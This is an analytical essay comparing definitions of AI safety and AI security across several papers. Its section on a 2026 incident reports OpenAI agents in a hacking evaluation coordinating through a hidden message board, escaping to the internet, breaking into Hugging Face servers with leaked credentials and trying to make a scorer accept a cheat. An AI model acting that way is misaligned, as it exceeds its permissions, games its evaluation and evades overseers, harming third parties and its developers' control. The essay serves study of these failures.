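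Security remained prominent in the centre's tasks. The U.S. Department of Commerce asked it to help develop ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems, which could easily include tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. It would also assess foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and international competition.

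The list of tasks partly supports that reading. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Jailbreaks are easy to demonstrate, so research on them clearly fits this programme. Kyle's concern about dangers from the models themselves, whose full extent he admitted nobody yet knew, is harder to fit into it.

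## Proposals to reserve each term for one class of failure

The British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes without settling what "safety" and "security" cover. Researchers had already been trying to define the terms for several years, usually by assigning each a different class of failure. Some distinguish failures by whether someone intended them, some by what is harmed, and others treat one term as a subcategory of the other.

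### Intended and unintended failures

Researchers published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in the two years to 2019, too many for most engineers or lawyers to follow. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) sorted machine-learning failures into two lists. An intentional failure is caused by "an active adversary" trying to subvert the system. In an unintentional failure, the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

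The first list has 11 attacks. It includes perturbation attacks, such as adding noise to a normal X-ray so that a model classifies it as abnormal, and physical adversarial examples, such as printed eyewear that fools face recognition. The second list has six entries, including reward hacking and natural adversarial examples. Fog and noise come under "common corruption", a robot knocking over a vase under "side effects", and a stop sign blown down by the wind under "incomplete testing".

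The definition of an unintentional failure fits reward hacking well, since a robot that covers a mess has done exactly what it was rewarded for. But it is a poor fit for a classifier that misses a pedestrian in fog, because the classifier's answer is not correct in any sense.

Natural adversarial examples are hard to classify for another reason, because people find them by searching for a model's errors. If a researcher finds a picture while building a test set, the model's error counts as unintentional, but if a fraudster finds the same picture while looking for one to submit, it becomes part of an attack.

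"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" also records whether each attack breaks ordinary rules on access. Seven of the 11 do not, including perturbation attacks. For example, an attacker can submit an altered X-ray just as any customer would submit a normal one. The EU AI Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" raises the same difficulty, because such an attacker may be authorised to use the system.

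The lists had some practical effect. According to the paper, two of whose five authors worked at Microsoft, the company changed its development process to give engineers a threat model to check their machine-learning systems against before release. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) refers readers to the 11 attacks, and its four examples of unintentional failure all appear in the list of six.

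Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define the two terms along these lines in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. Safety is a system's ability to avoid "causing unintended harmful outcomes", even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. Security is its resilience "against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A security problem therefore requires something worth protecting, a weakness, and an adversary, such as a hacker, a criminal organisation, a state or a malicious insider.

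Lin and colleagues put adversarial robustness, jailbreaks and prompt injection under security. Under safety they put natural changes in the data, misaligned goals and the risk that an AI system pursuing the wrong goal will threaten human survival. They think the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 blurred the distinction by counting malicious use as a safety risk, but they accept that a broad sense of "safety" can be useful in public debate.

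### What gets harmed, and which word contains the other

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings and security as preventing the surroundings from harming the system. Neither definition depends on intent, since threats to the system are "often adversarial" but need not be.

Khlaaf mainly objects to equating safety with alignment. In engineering terms, the goals that people want a system to pursue are requirements, and a system can meet its requirements and still do harm. For example, a delivery drone may keep to its schedule by flying dangerously low over a school. Developers therefore can't show that a system is safe just by showing that it does what they intended.

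Khlaaf also objects to the way AI developers use "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. Testers who get a language model to produce harmful answers are finding out what harm the model might do. Khlaaf considers that a safety question and would call the work "stress testing".

Qi and colleagues want anyone who manages the risks of AI to cover both safety and security, whatever the two are called, and do not reserve either word for one class of failure. They compare the two subjects in four respects: what people are protecting, what threat they assume, how they frame the problem, and how governments and courts assign responsibility. The same failure can resemble a security problem in one respect and a safety problem in another. When a programming mistake makes a chatbot reveal private data, for example, the data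 is something security engineers protect, but nobody attacked. In comparing how the problems are framed, they add that researchers judge security more harshly. A safety measure that prevents nine accidents in ten is considered a success, but a security defence loses much of its credit once a single attack gets round it.

In the blog post *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023), Thacker proposes "AI security" as the name for the whole field. Within it, alignment means preventing AI "from killing us", and safety means preventing it from saying harmful things. Thacker wants clearer terms because people looking for a job, a course or a discussion group can't tell what the labels cover. The post has narrower terms for the security of applications, models and software projects. Model security covers theft, poisoned training data and the supply chain, so an attack that puts a sticker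 on a stop sign belongs to the field but not clearly to any of its parts. Ghosh and colleagues instead place security inside safety.

In their 2026 survey of agents, Qi, Li and colleagues adopt Lin and colleagues' definitions but pair safety with robustness, and security with privacy, because the subjects in each pair share remedies. Limits on behaviour and training for varied conditions help with both safety and robustness, while security and privacy both rely on access rules, encryption and monitoring. The survey counts resistance to crafted pictures and prompt injection as part of robustness, whereas Lin and colleagues had placed it under security. It therefore covers protection against crafted pictures in the chapter on safety and robustness, even though that chapter defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm.

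### The checksum and the forger

Lin and colleagues explain their division with a message that Alice sends to Bob. A noisy line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation and checks his result against Alice's.

A simple checksum is the last digit of a sum. Alice sends Bob the digits 4, 1 and 7, which add up to 12, and the checksum 2. If noise turns the 7 into a 9, the digits add up to 14, so Bob calculates 4 instead of 2 and knows something went wrong. But Eve, who can intercept the message, can change the digits to 9, 1 and 7 and the checksum to 7. Bob also calculates 7, so he accepts the forgery.

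To stop Eve, Alice can use a message authentication code instead:

$$S=\mathrm{MAC}(m,k)$$

She calculates the code $S$ from the message $m$ and a secret key $k$ that only she and Bob know. Eve can still change the message, but without the key she can't work out the code that matches it.

Lin and colleagues conclude that accidents and attacks need different tools. The example better fits a slightly different division, between changes that leave the checksum alone and changes that come with a recalculated one. Eve defeats the checksum by recalculating it after she changes the message. A bored student could do the same for fun, and a faulty relay could do it without any intent, by garbling messages and attaching a fresh checksum before passing them on. An authentication code that Alice calculates and Bob checks would catch all three. Intent matters mainly because people who mean harm are the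 most likely to adapt to a defence.

The authentication code detects ordinary noise as well as deliberate tampering, though it can't repair a garbled message, which an error-correcting code can. In machine learning, defences against attacks and defences against accidents overlap less. In the tests on corrupted photographs, adversarial training made classifiers better at handling noise but worse at handling fog and low contrast. An authentication code also requires a shared secret key, and a car shares no key with the strangers who put up the signs it has to read.

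### The case for keeping them apart

The difference between chance failures and chosen ones affects how much a partial repair is worth. Suppose a model fails on a small set of inputs $B$, and ordinary use draws each input $x$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Over $N$ uses, the expected number of accidental failures is

$$N\cdot\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}(x\in B)$$

If the probability of failure in ordinary use is one in a million, ten million uses produce about ten failures. Let $B$ be the set of inputs that cause failure. A repair that removes half of $B$, weighted by how often each input occurs, reduces the ten failures to about five. An attacker who can choose the input needs only one member of $B$, so the same repair may only lengthen the search. Spending money on partial repairs can therefore bring steady returns in preventing accidents but very little protection against attacks.

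Khlaaf, like Rushby, traces software failures to faults in design, so the probability in the formula depends on how people use the model. A team that moves a self-driving car from sunny motorways to foggy towns has to estimate that probability again. Khlaaf recommends stating the conditions a system is designed for, such as clear weather on a motorway, before assessing its risks.

Safety and security also tend to need different experts, who may know little about each other's field. Qi and colleagues give the example of aviation, where safety work includes aircraft standards and operating procedures, and security work includes screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors.

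In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices already had to manage risks to safety, but the rules did not explicitly mention attacks. In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 legislation required them to. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that regulators should specify both safety and security. It is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence for reserving each word for one class of failure, because the regulator could name cybersecurity without narrowing the meaning of "safety".

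### Objections to sorting by intent

Intent is often unknown. A hospital may find a misread X-ray long before it learns whether a scanner or a person altered the image. Even when the facts are known, experts can classify the same failure differently. Siva Kumar and colleagues list the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an intentional attack, while Qi and colleagues place it in a grey area.

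One reply is that designers use these labels before anything has failed. They can require a classifier to withstand both random noise and crafted changes without guessing who will cause either. The distinction therefore remains useful for design and testing, but it is less useful for recording incidents or for a court deciding which legal duty applied.

A single remedy may also prevent both kinds of failure. For example, a car with a reliable map of stop signs could cope with a sign that is covered in stickers, hidden by fog or lying on the ground. The map would still need separate tests for accuracy and resistance to tampering, because a map that is accurate on ordinary days may be easy for an attacker to alter. Some remedies for the two kinds of failure conflict. Lin and colleagues note that openness about how a model works helps developers find faults but may reveal its weaknesses to attackers.

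Lin and colleagues accept that an attacker who hijacks a car can cause a "safety failure". This fits awkwardly with their definition of safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, since the attacker intended the crash. If "unintended" refers to what the designers wanted, the definition covers the crash, but every other successful attack that hurts someone is then a safety failure too, and the two categories overlap. Khlaaf's definitions allow for this overlap. Under them, harm to people is a safety matter whatever caused it, whether a car missed a sign because of fog or a sticker, and a safety assessment can treat an attacker as one more hazard.

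The last objection is that Chinese, Russian, German and Spanish each have a single word for safety and security (*anquan* in Chinese, *bezopasnost* in Russian). Qi and colleagues conclude that negotiators should spell out the difference more carefully. When the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, it often found safety techniques easier to share, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Chinese and Russian officials still had to know which kind it was offering. Similarly, a proposed treaty on "AI safety" that covers attacks could surprise governments used to treating the two subjects separately. The words alone are therefore not reliable, but a treaty can preserve the distinction in translation by describing the failures it covers.

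### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Lin and colleagues list only people and organisations as adversaries. But in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing its models' hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, but the agents rarely gave up. Agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another in a shared software store, and exploited the store to reach the internet. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198. Some then looked for solutions on Hugging Face,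 where they used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to take control of servers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days. Two employees of METR, an independent research organisation, wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test, and they spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to OpenAI, this gained them nothing, because its version of the program did not make the check they were worried about. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only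 at events from 7 to 13 July, so their findings don't cover everything the agents did.

It is hard to say whether the agents intended an attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, they had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". But one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the goal of finding a solution. A second held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

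For Hugging Face, the incident was an ordinary security breach, but OpenAI calls reward hacking a primary driver of it, and Siva Kumar and colleagues list reward hacking as an unintentional failure. The breach had no attacker if only people can be adversaries. If the agents count too, reward hacking could be an attack, and the lists of intentional and unintentional failures would overlap.

Khlaaf's definitions work better here because they don't require anyone to decide what the agents intended. The incident was a safety problem for OpenAI, whose system harmed its surroundings, and a security problem for Hugging Face, whose system was harmed by its surroundings. But the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the label for that depends on what counts as "the system". If the system is the model, it harmed its surroundings, which is a safety problem.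 If it is OpenAI's whole research network, the system was harmed from within, which neither definition clearly covers.

OpenAI (2026) planned to harden its research infrastructure, monitor the agents' reasoning more closely and speed up work on alignment. A security repair alone had already failed. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store and removed exposed credentials, which also erased the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who led the July response did not understand its significance. That gap may have had nothing to do with a division between safety and security, but it shows that a warning seen by one team can be missed by another that needs it.

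### Six failures compared

The table applies each proposal to six failures. Some entries are judgements, because most authors did not discuss all six failures and the survey by Qi, Li and colleagues covers only agents.

| Failure | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Qi and colleagues, by what is protected | Lin and colleagues | Khlaaf | Thacker | Qi, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spammer rewords a message to pass a filter | Intentional | Security | Security | Security | Security, in no named part | Robustness |
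| Fog hides a pedestrian from a car | Unintentional | Safety | Safety | Safety | No clear place | Safety and robustness |
| A sticker makes a car misread a stop sign and crash | Intentional | Security, then safety | Security, leading to a safety failure | Security for the classifier, safety for the passengers | Security, in no named part | Robustness, then safety |
| A curious user jailbreaks a chatbot | Probably intentional | Security of the guardrail | Unclear: deliberate but not malicious | Safety, if the answer could do harm | Safety, within security | A security threat, with some defences under robustness |
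| A training process exploits its judge | Unintentional | Safety | Safety | A failed requirement, and a safety problem if harm follows | Alignment, within security | Safety |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Unintentional for OpenAI; unclear for Hugging Face | Safety for OpenAI, security for Hugging Face | Safety, unless agents count as adversaries | Safety for OpenAI, security for Hugging Face | Alignment, within security | Safety for the agents' goals, security for the stolen credentials |

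Most of the proposals classify fog and spam the same way, but people could already tell those apart without new definitions. The proposals differ most over the jailbreak and the intrusion, where a common vocabulary would be more useful.

The fog and the exploited judge have similar labels in most columns, but they need different tests. A set of foggy photographs tests for the first, while the second requires a search for answers that the judge overrates. Qi and colleagues come closest to separating these cases when they contrast average failure rates with the worst case. But they associate the worst case with human attackers and list reward hacking among the safety problems, so a tester who followed their division could end up checking the judge only on ordinary answers.
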